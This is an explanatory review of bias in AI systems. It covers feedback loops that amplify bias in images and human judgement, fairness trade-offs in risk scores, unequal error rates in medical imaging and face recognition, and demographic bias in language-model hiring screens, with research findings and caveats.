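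In one collection of faces, women made up 59% of the happy people before this exchange and 92% afterwards. The share who looked Asian fell from 16.4% to 0.7%, and the share who looked 40 or older fell from 25% to 8%. In a collection of everyday scenes, the share of women among people dancing or making music rose from 23% to 66%.

The descriptions help explain the size of these changes. Most called the subject "person" or "they" and left out age and ethnicity, so the drawing model had to supply these details. The results reflected that model's defaults, which did not always match a familiar stereotype. Pictures of sport, for example, also became more female.

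The large experiments passed each photograph through the two models only once. In smaller tests with more passes, the pictures and descriptions soon stopped changing much, so the first pass probably caused most of the drift. The researchers used a model to label the age, sex and ethnicity of people in the generated pictures because there were too many to check by hand, so errors in those labels could also account for part of the measured drift.

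### People who learn from a biased system

People supply much of the data that models learn from, so a system that changes their judgement can affect later data even if nobody trains on its output. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) studied this in experiments with 1,401 participants. It reports effect sizes as Cohen's d, a difference divided by the standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

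In the first experiment, 50 people each looked at 100 sets of 12 faces, with half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but the participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image network trained on their 5,000 answers chose it 65% of the time.

Noise in the training labels explains much of this amplification. When the researchers trained the network on correct labels but switched just enough of them to create a three-point bias, the network's bias was also three points. When they trained it on random labels with the same three-point bias, it answered "more sad", the slightly more common label, every time.

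New participants then judged 300 sets of faces, answering each one before they saw the AI's answer. Any change in these first answers therefore had to come from the AI answers they had seen for earlier sets. Their average share of "more sad" answers rose from 49.9% before the exposure to 56.3% during it, a large effect (d = 0.84). In other versions of the experiment, participants saw answers from people, or the researchers misled them about the source. Each version had 50 participants.

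| Real source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| people | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| people | person | no significant change | no significant change |

Participants changed their answer 33% of the time when they disagreed with the AI, compared with 11% when they disagreed with a person. Both the AI's more consistent bias and the belief that the responses came from an AI influenced participants' answers.

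In the second experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right, and each worked with three AI programs in turn. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 percentage points, and one made large random errors. With the biased program, the participants' overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points (d = 0.28). With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points (d = 0.32). In longer follow-ups with 50 people each, the overestimate reached 5.0 points with the biased program (d = 0.72), and the average error fell by 3.6 points with the accurate one (d = 0.64).

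Participants thus absorbed only part of the program's bias, about a fifth in the longer test. They also believed that the accurate program had affected them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

The third experiment used a real product, Stable Diffusion. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. They had 100 people choose, before and after viewing images, which of six faces of different sexes and races was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants who saw the generated pictures chose the white man 32.4% of the time before and 38.2% afterwards. Among those who saw abstract patterns, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the groups was moderate (d = 0.46). Some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected, since they answered the same question before and after seeing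 pictures of financial managers.

Glickman and Sharot replicated the dots and financial-manager results themselves. An earlier paper, *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer*, also found that biased AI estimates of people's emotions shifted viewers' impressions of those people, but its design was too different to count as a replication. No one knows how long such effects last. The face experiment stopped one step short of a complete loop, because the researchers did not train a second AI on answers from the people the first one influenced.

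## Unequal errors in medicine and face recognition

A model that does not amplify bias can still make far more mistakes about one group than another. Researchers have compared errors across groups in detail in medicine and face recognition, where a shortage of examples is only one of several causes of the differences.

### What can be unequal

Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag people who probably have a disease. The results can differ between groups in three respects:

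- The selection rate is the share of a group that the model flags.
- The error rates are the false-positive rate, which is the share of healthy people whom the model flags, and the false-negative rate, which is the share of ill people whom it misses.
- The meaning of a flag is how often it is right. Scores can also differ in meaning. They are calibrated within groups if, among people with a score of 70%, 70% are ill in each group.

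When base rates differ between groups, a model can rarely treat them equally on all of these measures, though equality on each one sounds like a reasonable demand. In this example, half of group A and a fifth of group B have the disease, and the model works equally well for both by two standards.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 500 | 200 |
| Ill and flagged | 400 | 160 |
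| Healthy but flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of ill people missed | 20% | 20% |
| Share of healthy people flagged | 20% | 5% |
| Share of everyone flagged | 50% | 20% |

A healthy member of group A is four times as likely to get a false alarm. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR),

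where FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates, p is the base rate, and PPV is the share of flags that are right. The last two factors are 0.25 and 0.8 for both groups. The first is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, which gives 20% and 5%.

The hospital could require a false-positive rate of 20% in both groups. If the model still missed 20% of ill people, it would flag 160 healthy people in group B along with 160 ill ones. A flag would then be right 80% of the time in group A but only 50% in group B, so doctors would have good reason to take it less seriously for group B.

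Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. If scores are calibrated within each group, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of healthy people and y the average score of ill people, and require both to be the same in the two groups. Then in each group

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x,

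which rearranges to

p / (1 − p) = x / (1 − y).

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal too. The only exception is a model that predicts perfectly, with x = 0 and y = 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result applies to both human judges and software.

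Both papers address a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica journalists found in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The tool's maker replied that high-risk ratings were right about equally often for both groups. Both findings can be true because the groups reoffended at different rates in the data, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova's equation shows that the false-positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants even if COMPAS had missed the same share of reoffenders in each group.

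Which criterion to relax depends on what happens to the people who are flagged, so mathematics cannot settle the choice. Chouldechova considers a court that gives longer sentences to everyone rated high-risk. If the rating adds a year, and the false-positive rates for two groups are 20% and 5%, people in the first group who would not have reoffended serve on average 0.15 years, about eight weeks, longer than their counterparts in the second. When a flag brings medical help instead of punishment, the people the model misses lose out.

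### A risk score that predicted cost

All these criteria treat the recorded outcome as the truth, so none of them can detect measurement bias in the labels.

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments, and many use commercial software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used products, using its scores and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered enrolling those above the 55th.

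The software did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients had actual costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

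The reason is that less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several explanations, including poor transport, demands from jobs and children, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the causes, a model that predicted cost perfectly would still tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill white one.

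Of the patients above the 97th percentile, 17.7% were Black. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above that cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%.

That figure, which many later accounts repeat, comes from a simulation that used patients' actual illnesses. Real software has to predict them. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's own data, changing only the outcome to be predicted, the differences were smaller:

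| Outcome the model learned to predict | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The new model was better at finding sick patients, which the programme needed, though it was worse at finding expensive ones.

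More data of the same kind would not have fixed this. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. With the same patients and inputs, a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%.

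### Missed disease on chest X-rays

In medical imaging, researchers pay particular attention to under-diagnosis, where a model labels an ill patient healthy. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model trained on chest X-rays paired with doctors' reports. On 666 X-rays that three radiologists had also read, the model detected disease about as well as they did, but the share of ill patients it missed differed more between demographic groups than the share the radiologists missed.

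The comparison with radiologists is less certain than the paper suggests. Black patients supplied about 5% of the images in the full collection. If the test set had the same mix, it contained around 36 of their X-rays, and fewer with any particular disease. The researchers also tested CheXzero on a much larger collection from a hospital in Boston, where it wrongly labelled women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40 as healthy more often than others. Among women, this error rate differed by around 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

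Such a gap can arise in two ways. A model may be worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones within one group, perhaps because it had too few examples from that group. Or it may separate the two equally well in every group but give one group lower scores overall. If the hospital uses a single threshold, such as treating every score above 0.5 as positive, the model will miss more disease in the group with lower scores and raise fewer false alarms there.

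Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tried to distinguish these explanations. They tested 117 chest X-ray models, each for detecting one of 13 findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture. They measured how well each model separates ill from healthy using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. The AUROC therefore does not depend on a threshold.

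At each of the two hospitals that recorded race, no model's AUROC differed significantly between racial groups. But false-positive rates at the shared threshold differed significantly for 107 models at the Boston hospital and 54 at Stanford. In Boston, the typical gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false positives per 100 healthy X-rays, compared with about four expected by chance alone.

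Among Boston patients under 40, a typical model raised false alarms on 13% of Hispanic patients' X-rays without the finding, compared with 28% of white patients'. When the finding was present, the model detected it in 50% of Hispanic patients' X-rays and 70% of white patients'. The single threshold was in effect stricter for Hispanic patients, so the model raised fewer false alarms for them but missed disease more often.

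Adding examples from under-represented groups may not help much with this. Each model had an encoder that turns an image into numbers and a simple classifier that uses those numbers. Lotfinia and colleagues trained some encoders on the hospital's natural mix of patients and others on a mix that represented racial groups equally. The average gap in false positives was 8.9 per 100 with the natural mix, 9.6 with the balanced mix, and 9.3 with an untrained encoder.

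They did not identify why one group's scores are lower. One possible reason is that the disease is less common in that group, which would lead a well-calibrated model to give it lower scores on average. They also did not test whether separate thresholds would remove the gaps without harming anyone.

Their result also doesn't prove that the models separate ill people from healthy people equally well in every group. In Boston, the typical difference in AUROC was 0.060, and a difference had to exceed about 0.082 to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a moderate one. The AUROC differed significantly between age groups within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models. Changing thresholds alone would therefore not make those models equally accurate for young and old.

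Many published figures fit both explanations. The review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* attributes uneven accuracy to imbalanced training data, and cites a drop of about 11% in performance on Black patients with fluid around the lungs. But that figure comes from using a single threshold for all patients, so it could instead reflect a shift in scores. More examples may still help somewhat. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* reports that training first on artificial X-rays reduced the largest gap in under-diagnosis between groups defined by sex and race from 26 to 21 percentage points on the Boston data, although the margins of error overlap.

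Pooling patients from different hospitals can also create an apparent racial gap in model performance. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled all their patients, the AUROC differed significantly by race in 40 models. All the Hispanic patients and most of the Black patients came from Boston, while most of the Asian patients came from Stanford, so differences between the hospitals looked like differences between races.

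### Models that infer race from scans

Leaving race out of the records does not stop a model from inferring it. Yang and colleagues selected 480 chest X-rays with equal numbers from each group and trained a simple program to predict patients' race from CheXzero's internal numbers. The program's AUROC for identifying Black patients was 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Three radiologists with more than ten years' experience did barely better than chance. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, models can infer race from several kinds of scan, even after researchers alter the images to hide the obvious clues.

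A model that can infer race might not use it to diagnose disease. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for a connection by training 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays with different methods and settings. Models whose internal numbers contained more information about patients' age tended to have larger gaps in under-diagnosis between age groups, with a correlation of 0.82. For race and under-diagnosis of fluid around the lungs, the correlation was 0.71. The models may have used age and race as shortcuts, but something else about the training could have increased both the information and the gaps.

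An experiment by Askari and Golnari (*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, November 2026) gives more direct evidence for age. They took the numbers that existing models produce for each X-ray and removed the information that a linear model could use to recover sex, race or age. They then trained new classifiers on what remained. Gaps in under-diagnosis between age groups shrank, so classifiers trained on the original numbers had probably been using some of that information.

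Removing such information is not always good. Sex affects the risk of breast cancer, for example, so a model that ignored it would give worse advice. Yang and colleagues argue in the 2024 study that a model should depend on such an attribute only as much as the disease does.

### Corrections that fail at the next hospital

At the hospital that supplied the training data, several methods nearly closed the gaps in error rates with little loss of overall accuracy. Some gave more weight to smaller groups, and others trained the model to discard clues to age, sex or race. But as one would expect from Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps between groups in how well their probabilities matched actual outcomes.

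Yang and colleagues then tested the same models on X-rays from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The models with the best overall accuracy in Boston were usually the most accurate elsewhere, but fairness often didn't carry over. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and protected attribute that the researchers compared, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be *less* fair elsewhere. In another three, there was only a weak positive link between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere.

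A model trained at Stanford wrongly called ill men and ill women healthy at almost exactly the same rate there. On the Boston X-rays, the distribution shift raised that error rate by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, which opened a gap of about three points.

Choosing the model with the smallest gap in errors between groups on the data it was developed with was therefore a poor way to find one that would be fair elsewhere. On average, it worked better to choose the model whose internal numbers contained the least information about patients' age, sex and race. Even so, a hospital cannot rely on a developer's fairness figures and has to measure errors on its own patients.

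Hospitals often lack even the developer's figures. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* (Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews which found that studies of medical AI devices authorised in the United States often fail to report patients' race or ethnicity. The paper's own conclusions about the size of the disparities are less reliable, because the 27 works it includes break its stated selection rules. For instance, one is about waiting times in children's emergency departments, though the rules exclude both children and studies without AI.

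### Scanners, rulers and pen marks

Equipment can affect a model's accuracy more than a patient's demographic group does. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) describes a brain-scan model whose accuracy varied little by age, sex or race in most tests. The main differences were between makes of scanner, on two types of scan. Siemens machines had produced most of the training scans, so this looks like an ordinary gap in coverage, which scans from other makers' machines might close. The gap would still affect patients unequally if hospitals in poorer areas used different machines.

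Other errors come from incidental details in the picture. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) describes a model that learned to associate doctors' pen marks on the skin with cancer, and produced 40% more false positives when marks were present. In another dataset, many pictures came from a cancer clinic that used a different camera and often laid a ruler beside the growth. A model trained on these pictures could use the ruler and the camera quality as shortcuts for detecting cancer. A patient who photographs a mole at home with a phone has neither, so the model might miss a cancer. Adding more pictures from the same clinics would strengthen the shortcut.

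### From guessing gender to matching faces

Face recognition became the best-known example of unequal errors in 2018, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*. They tested three commercial programs that classified gender from photographs, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

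Poor coverage was a plausible cause. Buolamwini and Gebru found that about 80% of the people in one standard collection of faces, and 86% in another, had lighter skin. In a follow-up test published in 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, and IBM's from 34.7% to 17%. Microsoft said it had broadened its training data, but it had also improved the program, so the results cannot show how much the new data contributed.

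Police and border agencies use programs that judge whether two photographs show the same person. A false positive here means matching two different people, and a false negative means failing to match two photographs of the same person. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the results of testing 189 such algorithms by demographic group, using about 18 million photographs.

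Many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for some groups as for others. With good-quality visa application photos, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women also had more false positives than men. Some of the most accurate algorithms had much smaller differences, so gaps of this size are not inevitable.

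Several algorithms developed in China did not have raised false-positive rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that coverage matters, since Chinese developers probably train on more East Asian faces, though NIST did not examine anyone's training data.

False negatives varied much less, usually by a factor of less than three, and depended more on the photograph. In American police mugshots, taken under fairly uniform lighting, Black people had some of the lowest false negative rates. In poorer pictures from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates. Better cameras and lighting should reduce that gap, but they would not remove the gap in false positives, which appeared in good pictures too.

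### Thresholds and wrongful arrests

A small difference in false-positive rates matters when police search a large database. Suppose a database holds a million people from each of two groups. In one group, the program mistakes two different people for each other once in a million comparisons, and in the other once in 100,000. If police search for a suspect who is not in the database, they can expect about one false match from the first group and ten from the second.

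The program that British police use to search custody photographs had a far larger gap than this. In December 2025, the Home Office published tests of it by the National Physical Laboratory. At one of the looser settings, searches produced a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so the combined figure for Black people greatly understated the rate for Black women.

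A higher threshold reduced the gap but produced fewer leads. The Guardian reported that police chiefs had raised the threshold after learning of the bias, then reversed the decision when forces complained. The share of searches that returned a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm without significant bias.

London's Metropolitan Police also uses live cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist. In the year to September 2025, it scanned more than three million faces and counted ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. Ten is a small sample, and the force did not record the ethnicity of everyone who walked past. But even if half the passers-by had been Black, there would have been only about a 5% probability of eight or more of the ten false alerts being for Black people by chance alone. The watchlist may partly explain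 this. False matches usually involve people who look alike, so a watchlist with many Black people on it will tend to produce more false alerts for Black passers-by, even if the algorithm is equally accurate for everyone.

Most of the known wrongful arrests happened in the United States and followed searches of still pictures. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches from a shop. A program had matched a blurred image from the shop's camera with his old driving-licence photograph. A security contractor who had not seen the theft picked him out of a set of photographs. He spent about 30 hours in custody. In 2023, Detroit police also arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed.

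By January 2025, the Washington Post had found at least eight such arrests in the country. The true number is unknown, because police often do not tell defendants that they used face recognition. The newspaper found that officers had skipped basic checks, such as looking into an alibi, that would have cleared most of the eight.

Several faults contributed to these arrests. The camera image of the watch thief was poor. Such searches also commonly return a list of the most similar faces, however weak the resemblance, so if the culprit is not in the database, every name on the list is wrong. This is the same closed-set assumption that forces the classifier to call a toaster a cat or a dog. The witness then sees a photograph of someone the program selected for looking like the culprit, which makes a mistaken identification more likely. A more accurate algorithm would reduce such errors, but the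 last two faults would remain. When Williams settled his lawsuit in 2024, Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face-recognition result alone, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.

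## Hiring with language models

An employer that screens applicants with a language model gives it the job description, a résumé and instructions on what to judge. The model replies with a score, a yes or no, or the name of the better of two candidates. The employer's software then ranks the applicants or drops those below a cut-off, so the model's answer can determine whether a person ever reads the résumé.

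Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an earlier kind of screening tool after the tool had learned from past applications to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". A general language model can be biased without having learned from an employer's past decisions, because its biases can also come from the rest of its training text, from post-training, or from what happens while it is in use.

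### Changing only a name

To test for discrimination, economists send employers pairs of applications that differ in one detail. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with African American names. Researchers can run the same kind of test on a language model hundreds of thousands of times, which lets them detect effects far too small for a field experiment to detect.

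Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, combined 120 real, anonymised résumés with common male and female names, or with neutral names followed by pronouns. They asked seven models, in separate questions, how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them, and what to pay them. On average, the models hired women 14.46% more often than men with the same résumé. At that rate, a model that hired 50 of 100 men would hire about 57 of 100 women with the same résumés. The models also tended to rate women as better qualified.

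Yet five of the seven models recommended lower pay for women. The largest gap was in consulting, where one model recommended 89 cents for women for every dollar for men, though its gap across all industries was under three cents. The work began as a 2024 thesis and used models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, so current models may behave differently.

An average can also hide differences that cancel out. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues looked for such differences in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), using data from Malt, the European freelance marketplace where they work. They built 10,800 artificial profiles from details in real ones, covering every combination of attributes such as skills, experience, daily rate and name. They paired each profile with 16 software projects in France and asked one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate the chance of a hire on a ten-point scale.

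Too little experience lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points, and having no track record on the platform lowered it by 1.2. Replacing a European man's name with a European woman's changed the score by 0.002 points, and replacing it with an Arabic man's changed it by 0.001. Neither change was statistically significant.

The same weakness lowered some groups' scores more than others'. When a profile matched the project perfectly, men with Arabic names scored 0.026 points less than men with European names. Inexperience lowered their scores by 0.071 points less, so an inexperienced man with an Arabic name scored 0.045 points more than one with a European name. But having no track record on the platform lowered their scores by 0.068 points more, which left male newcomers with Arabic names 0.094 points behind those with European names. Holding a bachelor's degree instead of a master's lowered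 scores slightly more for men with Arabic names than for other men, and slightly less for women.

Hoffmann and colleagues warn that such patterns may amplify inequality in the labour market. This could happen for candidates close to a cut-off, but the differences are tiny compared with the effect of experience. However, the model gave more weight to personal characteristics when it ranked profiles side by side, so scoring candidates one at a time may understate the problem. The study excluded women with Arabic names because so few appear among the platform's developers.

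### Cues that remain without a name

Removing names from résumés does not remove every clue to a person's background. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote one plain résumé for each of 100 job advertisements in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each, keeping the qualifications the same but adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested the applicant was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. One version might mention Tamil and another volunteering at a mosque.

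The 18 models they tested could infer ethnicity and gender from these additions with few mistakes. The models inferred ethnicity almost entirely from the languages. When the researchers removed the languages from the résumés shown to Gemini 3 Flash, its score for identifying ethnicity fell from 0.97 to 0.13, where 1 is perfect.

In one test, each model chose between a résumé with these cues and the plain version. In the other, each model scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. Chinese men did best in both tests. Indian candidates did worst in the direct comparisons and Malay women in the scoring. The average gap between the best and worst groups was 6 to 7 percentage points, and the models' rankings of the groups agreed moderately or strongly.

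In the scoring test, every group should have tied for the top score on every job, but on average a group did so for only about 30% of jobs. A group can lose the top score by a single point, so the models may have judged the candidates similarly. Even so, irrelevant details could decide who gets an interview if an employer forwards only the highest scorers.

Some of the details may be relevant to hiring, since a robotics club, which the researchers used as a male cue, could suggest technical skill. But when they changed only the languages, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested, although none of the jobs required a particular language. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped cues, so their figures measure how susceptible the models are to them, and real résumés may produce smaller gaps.

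In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) had nine language models score about 10,000 real applications with the names removed. They counted a candidate as selected if the score was at or above the median. US regulators use a "four-fifths rule", under which a group's selection rate deserves scrutiny if it is below 80% of the most-selected group's rate. Eight of the nine models had selection rates below that threshold for at least one racial group. GPT-4o, for instance, selected 76.6% of Asian candidates, 68.5% of white candidates, 65.9% of Black candidates and 59.3% of Native American candidates.

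These applicants had different qualifications and applied for different jobs, so the gaps cannot show how much is due to bias. The researchers work for Eightfold, whose own hiring model did best in the comparison.

### Why the direction varies

Models now often favour groups that employers disadvantaged in older experiments, probably partly because of post-training. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) provide the best evidence in *Monocultural Biases*, because they tested models before and after post-training. They used ten models from ten providers, including Google's Gemma 3, IBM's Granite 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5.

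Each question presented a vacancy and two short candidate profiles, based on real US job advertisements and online career data. The researchers gave one candidate a name typical of Black or white men or women, and a graduation year that implied an age of at most 35 or at least 45. Each model answered 121,600 questions before post-training and the same number after it, covering 760 pairs of candidates in eight versions, each repeated 20 times.

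After post-training, none of the ten models significantly disfavoured Black candidates, and five slightly favoured them. Eight favoured women, by up to 10 percentage points. All ten disfavoured older candidates, by 1 to 13 points.

Some models changed a great deal during post-training. Gemma 3 went from choosing Black candidates 7.1 points less often than white ones to only 0.2 points less often. Granite 4 went from 6.5 points against Black candidates to 1.0 in their favour. Nemotron Nano 3's preference for women grew from 3.3 points to 9.8. These shifts fit a suggestion by Gerszberg and colleagues that models overcompensate when a question seems to carry a risk of bias. But the pattern is uneven, and without Gemma 3 and Granite 4, the average change for Black candidates is close to zero.

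Post-training made results worse for older candidates in eight of the ten models, with an average change of 3.6 points against them. The researchers could look for the stage responsible in one model, Olmo 3, because its developer publishes intermediate versions. The age gap grew from 5.1 to 10.1 points during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and hardly changed in later stages. Most of the improvement in matching candidates' qualifications to jobs came in the same stage. Earlier work found that social biases mostly form in pre-training, so age bias in hiring may be a partial exception, though the evidence about the stage comes from one model.

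The direction of the bias also depends on what researchers ask the model to do. The same models favoured women when choosing whom to hire and men when setting pay. In Singapore, the résumés of Malay and Indian women ranked above those of men from the same groups in direct comparisons, but below them in the scoring test. The kind of cue may matter too, because developers know that people test for bias with names, and post-training may cover names better than a résumé line that mentions Tamil or a mosque. A result for one model and one prompt is therefore poor evidence about other models or prompts.

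### When employers share a bias

If employers have different biases, an applicant whom one rejects unfairly can succeed with another. That is less likely if they all use the same model. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants in group A and 30% in group B. The share of qualified applicants whom all ten reject depends on how many separate models the employers use.

| | Group A | Group B |
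|---|---|---|
| Ten independent models | 0.2¹⁰, or 1 in 10 million | 0.3¹⁰, or 6 in a million |
| Two independent models, five employers each | 0.2², or 4% | 0.3², or 9% |
| One shared model | 20% | 30% |

In every row, the average applicant in group A gets two wrongful rejections out of ten, and the average applicant in group B gets three. Independent models spread these rejections over many people, so almost everyone passes somewhere, while a shared model gives them all to the same people.

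This assumes that each employer applies a fixed standard. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) considers a market in which 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, choosing the best one still available. A firm that loses its first choice moves down the list, so a candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another. Ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. A shared ranking can still affect who those ten are, and the paper describes it as especially concerning if they come disproportionately from one race or gender.

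Bone and colleagues measured how often their ten models turned down the same people. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine models chose that person less than half the time.

| Share of candidates excluded | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least excluded group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

If a coin toss had decided each model's preference, the figure would have been about 1% (11/1,024). Most of the rise after post-training came from closer agreement about qualifications. This isn't necessarily unfair, because a candidate who is clearly weaker than the rival should lose every time. But only the name and graduation year could have produced the differences between groups, because all eight versions of a candidate had the same qualifications. Age mattered most, with average exclusion rates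 of 20.1% for the older groups and 14.5% for the younger ones.

After post-training, the gap in exclusion rates between the most and least excluded groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, and the researchers conclude that exclusion became more unequal. But the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest fell from 2.9 to 1.8, so by that measure inequality fell.

The percentages also depend on the test's design. Every model compared each candidate with the same single rival, whereas a real applicant competes with different people at each employer. When the models rated candidates one at a time, exclusion rates were below 1% before post-training and between 47% and 55% after it. Older candidates still did worse. All the models were small enough to run on one graphics processor, so larger commercial models may agree more or less than these did.

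### Four million real applications

Better evidence about real applicants comes from an older kind of hiring software. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants had played online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, made by the company pymetrics. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the employer's current staff from random players, and the model recommended applicants who played like the staff.

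Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants is 90% of the rate for white applicants, so it passes the four-fifths rule. But an average can hide large gaps in individual jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. The model for the first job recommends 40 Black and 60 white applicants, and the model for the second recommends 70 Black and 60 white applicants. Together they recommend 110 Black and 120 white applicants, a ratio of 92%, but the ratio for the first job is 67%.

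When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the rule for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, compared with 5.3% for Asian applicants and 0.5% for white applicants. The positions that failed for Black applicants received 25.87% of all applications from Black people. This share is higher than 10.6% partly because a gap is more likely to be statistically significant in a position with many applicants. A press account by Sunil (2026), *Stanford study reveals bias toward Black and Asian applicants in AI hiring*, quotes the researchers as saying that 26% of Black *applicants* applied to such positions. In the paper, that figure is the share of applications, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position.

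The company had tried to remove bias from each model before using it, and the games did not ask about race. Failing the four-fifths rule does not prove that a model is unfair, since the rule compares only selection rates. The researchers did not examine whether the games predict how well people do the job, which an employer would have to show to justify the gap.

The software also rejected some people everywhere they applied. Among applicants to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, and if ten decisions at that rate were independent, only about one person in 6,000 would be rejected every time. That comparison is rough because some positions were much more selective than others, but the researchers' own analysis also found more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce. HR Dive reports that 10% of people with at least four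 applications got no recommendation.

Two features of the system help explain this. Applicants' game results stayed on file for 330 days, so a poor performance could count against them at several employers. Also, 42 of the models served more than one company, so if one of these models rejected an applicant at one company, the applicant would get the same result at the next company that used it. Human recruiters seem to behave differently. In an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, rejections followed almost exactly the pattern expected if each company decided independently.

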